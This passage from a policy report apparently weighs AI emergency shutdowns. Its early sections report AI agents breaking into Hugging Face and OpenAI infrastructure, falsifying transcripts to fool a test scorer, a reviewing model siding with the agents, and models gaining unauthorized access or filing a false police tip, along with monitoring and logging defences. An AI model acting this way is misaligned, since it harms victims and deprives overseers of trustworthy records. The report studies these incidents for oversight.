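Stopping the model also took time. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. In June, Anthropic had taken two models offline within hours. OpenAI was acting in stages and without a government order. It might have moved faster under one, but it would still have had to find every version on its own machines.

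Sources still disagree about what the agents were trying to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats OpenAI's early explanation that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR thinks most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. It bases this partly on an AI-generated classification of 100 agents, which its staff had no time to check carefully.

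People also disagree about how independent the investigation was. OpenAI limited it to seven questions and to events up to July 13, which excluded the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company could also redact nonpublic information. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one critic argued that nobody should call such a report independent, while another reader noted that OpenAI twice invited the investigators back for more data. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the cuts marked in the text.

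### What Anthropic found months later

The false murder tip was a much smaller failure, but it took far longer to come to light. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Filling in a web form is ordinary work for an AI agent, so a monitor looking for break-ins could easily have missed the false tip.

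Anthropic has also disclosed four more serious incidents, in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and described them in late July. The scan missed a separate batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found the fourth, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first public account, about six months after that break-in, did not include it.

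The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a million of them would produce about 481 false alarms, compared with four real incidents. People would have to sort through the alarms before calling a government official.

According to the same article, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The victims' records would show an attack, but only the records of the test setup would show that the model had been told its targets were not real. RAND's players wanted a way to distinguish an accident from an intentional attack. In these cases, Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests held the evidence needed to do that.

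Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected access to the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier acts much faster than any government order could, but it might not catch something like the false tip, because the model in that case was supposed to be using real websites.

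### The outages of November 2026

In November, officials faced the opposite problem, a series of failures that looked like an attack. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the sequence. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world on November 11. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network caused the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems on November 16, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems the next day. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the failures set off panic buying.

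The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI agents were not responsible. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The outages could still have been linked, but these explanations are ordinary and specific.

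AI played an indirect part in at least one outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems had failed to restart after technicians patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. An official who heard only that the failure was "related to AI" could have wrongly concluded that an AI system was out of control.

A real attack came to light in the same month. An unidentified intruder had breached an unclassified CIA system. Officials who correctly decided the outages had no common cause would still have had to investigate each event separately.

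The July break-in caused almost no disruption visible to the public, so officials who waited for such disruption would have missed it. The November outages stopped flights and delayed payments, and the same officials might have ordered a shutdown then, which would have been pointless because no AI system was out of control.

### Which records officials could trust

Private companies hold most of the evidence an official would want. The table lists the main kinds. The entry on transcripts draws on METR's findings, and the others are judgments based on how companies usually keep such records.

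| Evidence | Who holds it | Could the AI system have corrupted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the model's actions and reasoning | Developer | Yes; agents falsified parts of about 7 percent of those METR examined |
| Records of who copied the weights and where copies are running | Developer and cloud provider | Yes, if the system controls the machines that keep the records |
| Network traffic | Developer, cloud provider and network companies | Hard to do at an outside company, but encryption hides the content and relays can hide the source |
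| The victim's security logs | The organization under attack | Possibly, while the system is inside its network |
| Confirmation from a second organization | Another company, an evaluator or an agency | Hard to do, unless both organizations rely on the same records |

METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent ran one command but made it look as though it had run another. These attempts were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer and seldom seemed to be hiding anything from human investigators. METR found no case in which an agent had erased part of its transcript, but could not rule it out.

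Another weakness is that the evidence was collected late. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a critique of the investigation, points out that OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights on a system that ran it. METR doubts that they altered the messages much, partly because they had little reason to, but agents that expected a shutdown would have more reason. A developer could reduce the risk of tampering by continuously sending copies of its logs to a separate organization that its models cannot reach.

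There were also about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so the investigators could not read them all themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to review them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. METR never caught the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Checking the results with another developer's model could help in a real emergency.

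The best evidence in July came from comparing two companies' records. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. To hide the connection, the agents would have had to alter both companies' records in matching ways. A government office that received reports from victims and developers might have made this comparison several days earlier if OpenAI had reported its own warnings.

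### Reporting deadlines

Existing laws give developers days or weeks to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary EU code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

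The next table applies these deadlines to two dates in the OpenAI case: July 5, when responders found the compromised software service, and July 20, when the company linked its agents to Hugging Face. The comparison is hypothetical, because some of the rules might not have covered either event and New York's rule was not yet in force.

| Rule | Time allowed | Due date, counting from July 5 | Due date, counting from July 20 |
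|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | July 6 | July 21 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | July 8 | July 23 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | July 10 | July 25 |
| SB 53, other incidents | 15 days | July 20 | August 4 |

The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, at least eight days before any deadline in the last column. The 15-day limit proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act would also have expired too late. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, because the time is counted only from when the company knows what happened. OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection.

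Requiring companies to report warning signs could make more difference. A report due 72 hours after July 5 would have reached officials three days before the break-in. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that neither definition fit what it found on July 5 or the attack that followed.

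Officials would also need someone who could judge an early report. OpenAI's responders knew more about the July 5 compromise than any official would have, but the company restarted its hacking tests two days later.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts who arrive after an incident lose time learning how the company keeps its records. METR's team first visited OpenAI's offices on July 29 and received about 285 transcripts. It had to return twice, and on the last visit it received a much larger set that substantially changed its understanding of the attack. It published its findings on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

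Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for another organization, could start sooner. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

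These evaluators already know the company's systems, so they could give officials a second opinion. They could check whether an alarm came from a faulty test, ask for records before anyone deletes them, and challenge a decision to restart a test. They have less at stake in the company's products than its managers do. But a handful of people cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they would depend on automated monitors. If they used the company's monitors and logs, they could repeat its mistakes.

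They also depend on the company's goodwill. METR took no payment for the July investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it needs good relationships with AI companies and that worries about discouraging future cooperation affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

In an emergency, an evaluator would most need to be able to call a government official without first asking the company's permission. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can demand records by law, while METR's staff have only the access that Anthropic agreed to give them.

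## What have past internet shutdowns cost?

The collateral cost of a shutdown order helps determine how strong the evidence for it should be. The closest real figures are estimates of losses from internet shutdowns that governments imposed on their own people during protests, elections, wars and school exams. For roughly 2025, one website puts worldwide losses at $19.7 billion, but a nonprofit using a different method puts them at about $83 million.

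### How the estimates work

The most widely used method starts with the size of the internet economy. Darrell West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, calculated the cost of a national shutdown as follows. (He is not the former Cyber Command lawyer who wrote about shutdown law.)

Cost = GDP × fraction of the year × internet's share of GDP × 2.54

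The last number is 1 for the direct loss plus 1.54 for losses elsewhere, based on an estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 other jobs. For a regional shutdown, he also multiplies the result by the share of the population affected.

This formula assumes that the whole internet economy stops and that nobody makes up the loss later. If a customer buys shoes on Friday because the store's website was down on Monday, the formula still counts a lost sale. It also treats a ratio of jobs as a ratio of money, although few of those supporting jobs would disappear in a week. These assumptions raise the estimate, but the formula also lowers it by leaving out the damage to investors' confidence and to the productivity of workers outside the internet economy.

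NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, used this formula and a similar one for African countries to build an online calculator, the *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST). NetBlocks calls the tool's results "rough estimates". The last listed data update was in November 2021.

*The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that Facebook paid for, estimates that a shutdown costs $23.6 million a day per 10 million people in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in moderately connected ones and $0.6 million in the least connected. Deloitte based these figures on studies of how much faster economies grow when people use more data. It warns that the figures may be upper bounds for very short shutdowns, because the studies measured benefits that build up over years. But the studies looked at modest increases in use, so they provide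 little evidence about what happens when a country loses its connection entirely.

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, helped launch COST in 2018 and later built a rival called NetLoss. *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) argues that the older formulas may exaggerate losses because they ignore everything else that could be hurting an economy at the same time. Its model first predicts shutdowns from factors such as elections, unrest and earlier shutdowns, then checks whether countries with more predicted shutdowns have lower GDP, higher unemployment or less foreign investment.

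The second step works only if the factors that predict shutdowns don't affect the economy except through shutdowns. That is doubtful, since a government that often cuts the internet may scare off investors for other reasons too. The researchers describe their results as correlations. When they tried two other statistical methods, the estimated effect on GDP was still negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

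A more convincing study would compare sales or wages in a district that lost its internet with those in a similar district that kept it. Such studies are rare, and they are hard to do well because the district that lost its internet often also had riots and a curfew. The best comparisons are of places that gained a connection. In 2019, the economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen found that employment rose in African areas that got faster internet from new undersea cables, compared with areas that did not. That suggests a long disconnection would destroy jobs, but it does not show how much a week-long shutdown would cost.

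Surveys of companies are easier to carry out. Tagat and colleagues cite a World Bank report on Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021 and restricted the internet. More than a third of the companies surveyed said poor access had severely constrained their business. Surveys can show which companies were hurt, but managers may struggle to separate the shutdown's effect from the coup's.

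### One week in the United States, by two methods

Darrell West applied his formula to a week-long national outage in the United States. In 2016, the country's GDP was about $18.4 trillion, and he put the internet's share at 6 percent.

- **Brookings:** $18.4 trillion × 7/365 × 0.06 gives a direct loss of about $21 billion. Multiplying by 2.54 gives about $54 billion.
- **Deloitte:** The population was about 323 million, or 32.3 groups of 10 million. Multiplying 32.3 by $23.6 million and by 7 days gives about $5.3 billion.

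The Brookings estimate is ten times Deloitte's for three reasons. The 2.54 multiplier accounts for a factor of about 2.5. The Brookings formula also counts 6 percent of output as directly lost, while Deloitte's rate works out to about 2 percent, which accounts for another factor of 3. The remaining factor of 1.3 arises because Deloitte's flat rate per person does not reflect that Americans are richer than people in its average highly connected country.

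For an outage of a day or two, the lower figure seems more believable, because people can postpone many purchases and much of their work. As the outage continues, they run out of things to postpone. Deloitte cites a study of a simulated ten-day internet outage at car-parts makers in the American Midwest, in which the losses grew toward the end. But both formulas assign the same cost to the tenth day as to the first.

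The gap is even wider for one day without internet in India, for which *Net Loss* reports $1.43 billion from COST and $68 million from its own model, a 21-fold difference. NetLoss estimates for India also differ from each other, by a factor of nearly a thousand per day. A table in the same paper gives $8.0 billion for an additional day, after adjusting for local prices, while a worked illustration in the Internet Society's (2025) guide to the calculator gives $83 million for ten days, or about $8 million a day.

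The guide's figure is so low partly because its formula multiplies the cost of a shutdown by the share of the year's shutdowns that were of the same type. In the illustration, 35 percent were full shutdowns and the rest only blocked particular services, so the formula cuts the cost of a full shutdown by 65 percent. There seems to be no reason for a full shutdown to cost less because the government also blocked some apps that year.

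### Egypt, India and Iran

On January 28, 2011, during the protests that brought down President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government cut nearly all internet service for five days. It also shut down mobile phone networks for part of that time. AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports that the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) estimated the cost at $18 million a day, or $90 million in all.

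The OECD's $90 million estimate for Egypt is the most famous figure for any shutdown. It covers only the revenue lost from the blocked services themselves, according to CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services*, a summary from an African technology policy group. It leaves out losses in e-commerce, tourism and call centers. Applying the Brookings multiplier would raise it to about $229 million. The OECD also warned that Egypt would find it harder to attract foreign companies. That cost could exceed either figure, but nobody has measured it.

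The August 2026 trends report by the Internet Society (2026) describes India's shutdowns as almost exclusively regional, often covering single districts. Darrell West counted 22 disruptions in India in the year to June 2016 and put their cost at $968 million. In 2018, ICRIER, a research institute in New Delhi, estimated that about 16,000 hours of shutdowns between 2012 and 2017 had cost India $3 billion.

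Estimates of what local shutdowns cost can be badly wrong. Darrell West estimated that cutting mobile internet in Rohtak, in northern India, for a little over a week in February 2016 cost $190 million. Rohtak and the neighboring district of Jhajjar had about 2 million people, so the loss would be about $95 per person, while the average Indian produced only about $30 worth of goods and services in a week. The estimate makes sense only if the shutdown covered a much larger area than the two districts.

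Iran imposed the longest recent near-total national shutdown in 2026, after two shorter ones. The first cut most international traffic for several days during its war with Israel in June 2025. The second began on January 8, 2026, during mass protests, and had lasted more than 90 hours when TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world's population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026) described it. The third began on February 28, during another war. It lasted 88 days, according to Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026), and the government then restored access gradually. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that traffic stayed below 1 percent of earlier levels until the recovery began in late May.

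Iran has about 90 million people and falls near the top of Deloitte's middle group for internet use. At Deloitte's daily rate, the 88 days would have cost about $5.2 billion, or roughly $1.6 billion after adjusting for income, because Iran is much poorer than the average country in that group. Both figures are rough, and Deloitte expects long shutdowns to cost much more than its daily rate implies. Iran's communications minister acknowledged direct losses and falling revenue in the digital economy, according to MTV Lebanon's *وزير الاتصالات الإيرانية*. *The Internet Blackout Did More Than Disconnect Iran* (Miller, 2026) also describes harm to jobs and investment, but it appeared in an outlet that opposes the government. Nobody can cleanly separate the damage caused by the blackout from the damage caused by the war.

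| Shutdown | Length | What people lost | Estimated cost | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | 5 days | Nearly all internet service; mobile phones for part of the time | $90 million | Counts only revenue from the blocked services |
| Rohtak, India, 2016 | Over a week | Mobile internet | $190 million | Exceeds the likely output of the area |
| India, 2012–2017 | About 16,000 hours in total | Mostly regional mobile internet | $3 billion | Adds up many different local shutdowns |
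| Iran, February–May 2026 | 88 days | Nearly all traffic | Roughly $1.6–5.2 billion | Applies a 2016 rate for short shutdowns |

### The annual totals

Three organizations publish worldwide figures on shutdowns. Access Now, a digital rights group, counts them with a coalition of more than 366 organizations. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) presents its latest count. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* covers only major government-imposed shutdowns and uses COST to estimate their cost. The Internet Society's online tracker, *Internet Shutdowns*, uses NetLoss. The table shows the tracker's figures from early January 2026.

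| Source | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now | 313 | 52 | None given |
| Top10VPN | 212 | 28 | $19.7 billion |
| Internet Society | 96 | 14 | $83 million over 12 months |

Counts of shutdowns are more reliable than the cost estimates, but they depend on how a shutdown is defined. A two-day suspension in one Indian town, a national blackout and a block on a single app can each count as one. The trend is clearer because Access Now has used similar methods each year. The 2025 count was a record, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*. Better monitoring could explain some of the increase. Governments also sometimes blame technical faults for deliberate cuts, and the Internet Society finds the two increasingly hard to tell apart.

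Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of Top10VPN's $19.7 billion total. Of that, $3.73 billion comes from a restriction that let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load. Top10VPN treated those websites as completely unavailable and calls the result a "high-level approximation". It also stops counting the cost of a social media block after 365 days because it assumes people have moved to other platforms by then. People surely start moving much sooner, so Top10VPN probably overstates the cost of long blocks.

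The website reviews virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But it publishes its data and methods, which makes its figures easier to check than most. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) misreports one of these figures, attributing the $19.7 billion to 28 blackouts when 28 was the number of countries.

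Neither total is suitable for predicting what an AI shutdown would cost. The Internet Society's $83 million looks far too low for a year that included national blackouts, and Top10VPN's $19.7 billion comes from a formula that assumes nobody adapts.

### Harm that GDP does not record

GDP measures what a country produces, so a lost dollar counts the same whoever loses it. But a large company can absorb a week of lost sales more easily than a driver who finds customers through an app and lives on each day's pay. In India, workers in the national rural jobs program have to record their attendance through an app, and Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that some had lost wages because of shutdowns. Some poor families also couldn't get their subsidized food because the shops had to check their identity online.

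Tagat and colleagues note that shutdowns can interrupt payments from relatives abroad. These payments are not part of GDP, because the family receiving them has not produced anything. A household that depends on them could therefore run out of money for food without any change in the official cost of the shutdown.

People also lose contact with doctors and with each other. In March 2015, Pakistan cut mobile service around a military parade near Islamabad, which Darrell West notes affected a major hospital and an airport. During the June 2025 war, the Israeli military posted evacuation warnings on social media that many Iranians could not see because their government had cut the internet. A shutdown meant to protect the public from an AI system could prevent people from learning what the danger was and what to do about it.

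Blackouts can also hide violence. The political scientist Anita Gohdes found in 2015 that Syrian government forces killed significantly more people during internet blackouts than at other times. Her evidence suggests that the government timed blackouts to support military attacks, so it does not mean that every blackout causes killings. Her finding is a good reason to require outside monitoring of any long disconnection.

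### Exemptions and workarounds

Past shutdowns would probably have cost more if everyone had lost access. In Egypt, the provider Noor, which reportedly had 8 percent of the market, stayed online for about three days after most others went down. Radsch (2011) considers it well-founded speculation that the government spared Noor because it served international companies such as Coca-Cola and ExxonMobil. Iran has built a domestic network that can keep banks and local apps running without foreign connections. Some officials and journalists there also have special SIM cards with unfiltered access. In 2025, Russia announced a list of approved services, including government websites and online stores, that would keep working when it cut mobile internet.

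Narrowing a shutdown also lowers its cost. According to Top10VPN, Jordan's 2025 restrictions to prevent exam cheating affected only messaging apps near exam centers, for at most 90 minutes at a time. Top10VPN considered the cost too small to include in its report.

People without an exemption find other ways around a block, and often pay for them. In *Iran's Internet Blackout Economy*, Aslani (2026), who writes for the same opposition outlet as Miller, describes a VPN market in Iran worth billions of tomans, which he says the government has acknowledged. Much of that money passes from users to sellers, so it is more a burden on households than a loss to the whole economy. Workarounds can reduce the loss to the economy by letting some business continue. EconoTimes reports that bitcoin activity in Iran recovered from about 20 percent of its usual level to more than 75 percent during the 88-day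 blackout, though this does not prove that ordinary households could reach their money.

If workarounds become common, a government may choose a more drastic measure. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that Iran's deputy communications minister warned that if Starlink, a satellite internet service, spread widely, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead.

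In an AI emergency, exempting banks and hospitals from an internet shutdown would save money and lives, but a rogue AI could use the same connections. In the formula for the evidence threshold, each exemption lowers the collateral cost, *C*, but may also lower the share of the loss averted, *s*. Exemptions may also shield the officials who order a shutdown from its effects, which gives them less reason to end it.

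### Did the shutdowns work?

Governments usually say they shut down the internet to stop rumors, prevent violence or keep students from cheating. Research on protests gives little support to the first two reasons.

Navid Hassanpour, a political scientist, studied Cairo during the 2011 shutdown and found that protests spread from Tahrir Square to many more parts of the city. He argues that people who couldn't follow events online went outside to find out what was happening, and met others who were doing the same. However, activists had already planned large demonstrations for the Friday when the shutdown began, so the protests might have spread anyway.

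Jan Rydzak found in 2019 that violent protests in India tended to escalate during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful ones was less consistent. He suggests that a peaceful march takes more communication to organize than a riot. A year later, he and two colleagues found that protests in several African countries generally continued during shutdowns. These studies make it hard to argue that shutdowns reliably prevent violence. They cannot show that shutdowns made it worse, because officials tend to cut the internet where they already expect trouble.

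The evidence on exam cheating is thinner. Top10VPN reports that Algeria, which had repeatedly cut the internet during exams, apparently did not do so in 2025. That suggests officials thought they could manage without a shutdown, but it does not show whether more students cheated.

A complete internet shutdown could hinder an AI system more than it hinders a protest, because protesters can still meet in person, while software on a disconnected server cannot move to another one. An incomplete shutdown might hinder an AI system less, because a capable system could search for the remaining connections much faster than people can.

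### From past blackouts to an AI emergency

US GDP has grown to about $30 trillion since 2016. With its other inputs unchanged, the Brookings formula now gives a cost of about $88 billion for a week-long national outage. Deloitte's rate of about 2 percent of output gives about $11 billion. In the earlier invented example, a broad shutdown that would avert $500 billion of damage was worth ordering if the probability of danger was above 6 percent. That threshold would be about 18 percent using the Brookings estimate and about 2 percent using Deloitte's. The probability after a single alarm in the example was 9 percent, so a government that hadn't studied the cost beforehand could not tell whether that alarm justified a shutdown.

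Both figures could be too low. Most past shutdowns happened in countries where fewer businesses depended on the internet, and many affected only mobile phones or social media. An American company may keep its payroll, inventory and customer records with a cloud provider. The Brookings formula would count a supermarket that can't process payments as part of the ordinary economy, even though it might have to close. The formula's 6 percent share for the internet economy measures spending on the internet, which is much smaller than spending that depends on it.

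The cost of cutting a country's foreign links also depends on where the services people use are hosted. When Iran cuts its links, Iranians lose services that run abroad, while some domestic services keep working. The United States hosts many of the services that other countries use. If it cut its foreign links, Americans could keep using much of what runs at home, but businesses in Europe, Asia and Latin America could lose access to their email, files and software. An estimate of the cost to US GDP would omit nearly all of the harm abroad.

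Other differences could make an AI shutdown cheaper than these figures suggest. It might last only hours, and companies could recover many delayed sales afterward. If the AI system was already disabling banks and phone networks, only the additional damage would count as a cost of the shutdown. Officials would also have a strong reason to lift the order once the danger had passed, whereas a government that cuts the internet to stay in power may benefit from keeping it off.

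## What would a shutdown do to hospitals, power grids and payments?

Technical failures and cyberattacks have already cut hospitals, emergency phone lines and banks off from systems they depend on. These events are better evidence of how a shutdown order could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI than GDP estimates are. The most serious finding comes from attacks with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's computers until it pays. Patients already in a US hospital when such an attack began were about 20 to 40 percent more likely to die there.

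### Hospitals that lost their computers

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Staff had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, studied the effect on hospitals using a system they had built to detect ransomware. The system checked from outside every few hours whether hospitals' internet services were responding.

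The study found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or about a third. It linked 239 of the 1,098 affected services directly to patient care, including health records, medical scans and fetal monitors. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent of the disruptions that could be timed with address scans lasted more than 48 hours.

This method cannot show whether any patient was harmed. CrowdStrike also objected that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks used its software, and Microsoft's cloud had a separate failure around the same time. Still, one set of scans of the connections hospitals use to share records found 128 failures that day, compared with about six on a typical day beforehand.

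The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. It covers 74 ransomware attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using billing records from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. People still in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, so the researchers compared the gap in deaths between these two groups at attacked hospitals with the same gap at other hospitals. They attributed the extra deaths at attacked hospitals to the attacks.

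The death rate among these patients rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21 percent, compared with other hospitals in the same state, and by 1.2 points, or 36 percent, compared with hospitals attacked later. That is roughly 8 to 12 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients. The final version's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives an increase of 34 to 38 percent.

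The 0.77-point estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, which may mean that some patients who died in the hospital would otherwise have died soon after leaving it. But the increase was larger, 1.3 to 1.9 points, in the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the disruption was causing deaths.

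Attacked hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients in the first week, and nearby hospitals took in most of the rest. McGlave and her colleagues found no rise in deaths at those nearby hospitals, but the extra patients strained them. Dameff, Tully and colleagues studied two emergency departments near hospitals that were under attack for a month (*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, 2023). More ambulances arrived, waits grew longer, and more patients left without being seen.

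The ransomware figures might understate the danger of a regional network disconnection, which could disable neighboring hospitals too and leave patients nowhere else to go. They could also overstate it, because attacked hospitals took two to three weeks to return to normal, while a shutdown might last only hours. Nobody has measured deaths in a short outage that affects every hospital in a region.

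### Hospitals that switched themselves off

The worldwide WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and some other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). At 34 of them, infected computers locked staff out. The other 46 had disruption without reporting an infection, in some cases because they had turned off email and other systems as a precaution while they waited for national advice.

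The NHS identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated that the total was about 19,500. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere, but nobody recorded how many. Turning off email also made it harder for national officials to reach the trusts, so staff shared information on WhatsApp. A vague public warning about a rogue AI could lead hospitals to improvise shutdowns in the same way, even if no order covered them.

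Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* that infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day but had no increase in deaths. They acknowledged that deaths are a crude measure of harm. A later study of a different question, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, links WannaCry to a higher index of hospital deaths in 2017. But the attack disrupted services for only about a week, so it probably can't explain a difference in full-year figures. The hospitals it hit may already have had other problems.

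### Records, devices and communication

A shutdown could deprive hospitals of their records, their devices or their communications, and hospitals have different ways to cope with each loss.

Staff who lose electronic records can use paper, but they make mistakes. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) examined an unplanned failure of the intensive-care records system at a London hospital and found 26 medication errors across 47 patients. Some of those errors might have happened anyway. Practice and a recent copy of each patient's records on a local machine would help. After the CrowdStrike outage, the Boston hospital system Mass General Brigham worked on its procedures for treating patients without the internet or electronic records (Healthcare Brew, *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*).

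Paper can replace electronic records more easily than it can replace medical devices. McGlave and her colleagues found that hospitals' Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44 percent during the first week of a ransomware attack. Shutting down a distant data center would not normally stop a bedside ventilator, but it could prevent a specialist from seeing a scan or stop software that controls how a device gives drugs.

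Losing communications may be the most dangerous effect for a hospital, because the hospital cannot fix it alone. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, Portuguese hospitals could not coordinate with each other or with the emergency services, according to *When the lights went out*. The national emergency number, 112, was temporarily unreachable. Generators kept some hospital equipment running but could not restore the phone networks outside. The health minister said staff later dealt with every missed call, but this would not have helped anyone who needed an ambulance at once.

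### Emergency calls

A telephone network outage can block emergency calls. On July 8, 2022, a mistake during an upgrade brought down the Canadian carrier Rogers, which had more than 12 million customers. Most had no service for about a day. When a phone can't find its own carrier, it normally uses any available network to call for help. But Rogers' towers kept transmitting after the network behind them had failed, so many phones stayed connected to a carrier that could not complete the call.

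Rogers' engineers had trouble fixing the network because they relied on it to manage their equipment and talk to each other. A review for Canada's telecommunications regulator found that the engineers took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Officials who ordered a network disconnection could face the same problem when restoring service, unless engineers had a separate way to communicate.

In September 2025, a failed firewall upgrade at the Australian carrier Optus blocked hundreds of calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero. Optus took about 13 hours to restore the service. Its monitoring did not reveal the problem because ordinary calls still worked. The company initially linked four deaths to the failure, though police thought it unlikely to have contributed to one of them. Nobody can say with confidence how many of the other three people would have lived if the calls had gone through.

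Other carriers' networks kept working during both failures. An order that cut off every mobile network in a region would remove that alternative, so it should exempt emergency calls and require someone to test them as soon as it takes effect.

### Why losing a large customer disturbs the grid

A power grid stores very little energy, so generators must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using. When a large data center suddenly disconnects, they briefly produce too much:

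1. The turbines keep pushing the generators as hard as before, but the generators have less electrical demand to work against.
2. The surplus energy makes them spin faster. The grid's frequency depends on their speed, so it rises above its normal 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz).
3. Automatic controls start to reduce the generators' output within seconds, and operators then rebalance the system.
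4. If the frequency rises too far first, generators may disconnect to protect themselves. The surplus can then turn into a shortage and cause blackouts.

A short calculation shows why the size of the grid matters. The energy stored in the spinning machines, *E*, grows with the square of the frequency, *f*, so *E* = *kf*² for some constant *k*. If the surplus power is *P*, the stored energy grows at the rate *P*:

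*P* = 2*kf* × (rate of change of *f*)

Replacing *k* with *E*/*f*² gives:

Rate of change of *f* = *fP* / (2*E*)

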